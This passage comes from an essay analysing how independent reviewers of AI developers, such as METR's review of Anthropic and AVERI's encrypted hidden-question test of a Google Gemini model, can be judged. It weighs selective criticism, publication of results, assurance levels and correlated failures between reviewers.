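Now suppose the alternative is a selective reviewer that holds back criticism only in the tenth of those cases where it would hurt the developer most, and so publishes serious criticism in 54% of reviews. Three critical reviews in a row then raise the probability that the reviewer is free from 50% to only 58%. A record of criticism is good evidence that a reviewer isn't generally timid, but weak evidence that it would publish the few findings that might matter most.

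It therefore helps to ask how much a criticism harmed the developer's interests. METR's May review came out months after Anthropic had released Opus 4.6, and METR agreed that the risk was very low, so the review gave Anthropic no reason to withdraw the model. The November finding was more alarming, but Anthropic may not have minded it. Amodei had already called for a slower pace, McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and investors may like a company whose products improve quickly. METR's objection to "less than two" was probably more awkward for Anthropic, because it concerned whether the company had reached its own threshold. A reviewer would show independence more clearly by arguing, before a launch, that the developer should delay it.

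Readers can learn more if reviewers keep a record of how their criticism changed. METR sent Anthropic an itemized list of disagreements on March 25, a draft review on April 14 and two finished versions on April 27. METR published both finished versions and recommended the original, so readers can see which objections it dropped in response to the expected edits, but not whether anything disappeared between the March list and the April versions. A reviewer could give its first list to a third party, who would later confirm whether the published review addressed every item.

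### AVERI's test of a Google model

AVERI's August 2026 encrypted test with Google DeepMind, described earlier, has almost the opposite strengths. The hidden questions came from an unused reserve set belonging to the benchmark organization MLCommons, and only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers. AVERI took no payment for the work, although it accepts API credits from Google DeepMind.

The review's weakness is how little the public learned from it. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and neither published a safety score for the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The test was a trial of the encryption method, so the lack of a published score isn't necessarily suspicious, but readers can't use the test as evidence that the model is safe or unsafe.

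The trial is better evidence that a developer can take a test without seeing the questions. The public technical report disclosed that some code was not inspected and that Google had a role in verifying the machine, although its 30 authors included people from Google as well as AVERI. The model was also small and inexpensive, and Google had released it more than a year earlier, so Google had little to lose from the result. A more demanding trial would use the same method on an unreleased flagship model, with an agreement beforehand to publish the score.

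### Why a single score would mislead

A single score for independence can be misleading, because a secret veto can make everything else in a review irrelevant. If each of the seven rows in the procedure were worth two points, a review with full marks on six rows and zero for a secret veto would score 12 out of 14. A review with small weaknesses on four rows might score only 10, but it would usually deserve more trust.

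How much weight each criterion deserves also depends on the claim being judged. AVERI would score high on keeping its questions secret and low on publishing results. Secrecy matters most to someone who wants to know whether the method works, and publication matters most to someone deciding whether to use Gemini, so an average score would help neither of them.

Reviewers also differ in their access, which affects what they can verify. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how confident readers can be in an audit. At the lowest level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the highest, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at that level. An auditor with no ties to a developer could still reach only the lowest level, so it's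 more useful to describe the reviewer's ties and what it could verify in separate sentences.

### Two reviewers with different ties

A second reviewer can make up for some of the first reviewer's dependencies if its own are different. The earlier formula for two checkers' misses also applies here. Suppose each of two reviewers has a 30% chance of failing to report a serious flaw, and a third reviewer with fewer ties has a 15% chance.

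| Who reviews the work | Chance that nobody reports the flaw |
|---|---|
| One reviewer with fewer ties | 15% |
| Two reviewers with unrelated reasons for failing | 9% |
| Two reviewers who often fail together (correlation of 0.6) | 21.6% |

The pair does better than the single reviewer as long as the correlation is below about 0.29. It might well be higher than that for two reviewers who both need the developer's permission for their next project. If one needs access from the developer and the other works from public data on a university salary, they are less likely to stay silent about the same problem.

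Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own private questions on Gemini using the same encryption method as AVERI. The two have different funders, since the institute is a government body and AVERI is a nonprofit supported by donors. But both evaluations needed Google's cooperation. A third evaluation, run by someone who bought ordinary access to Gemini, would add independence from that cooperation.

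Anthropic's speed of progress shows why reviewers with fewer ties to developers can't simply replace those with more. As thezvi points out, someone using only the scores of released models could argue that the pace had hardly changed, apart from a jump with Mythos. The acceleration became clear only when METR added Anthropic's unreleased models, which Anthropic had given it access to. An analyst with no ties to Anthropic would have missed this, but could still recompute the public part of METR's trend. If the two disagreed about models that everyone can test, readers would have good reason to doubt METR's account of the unreleased ones.
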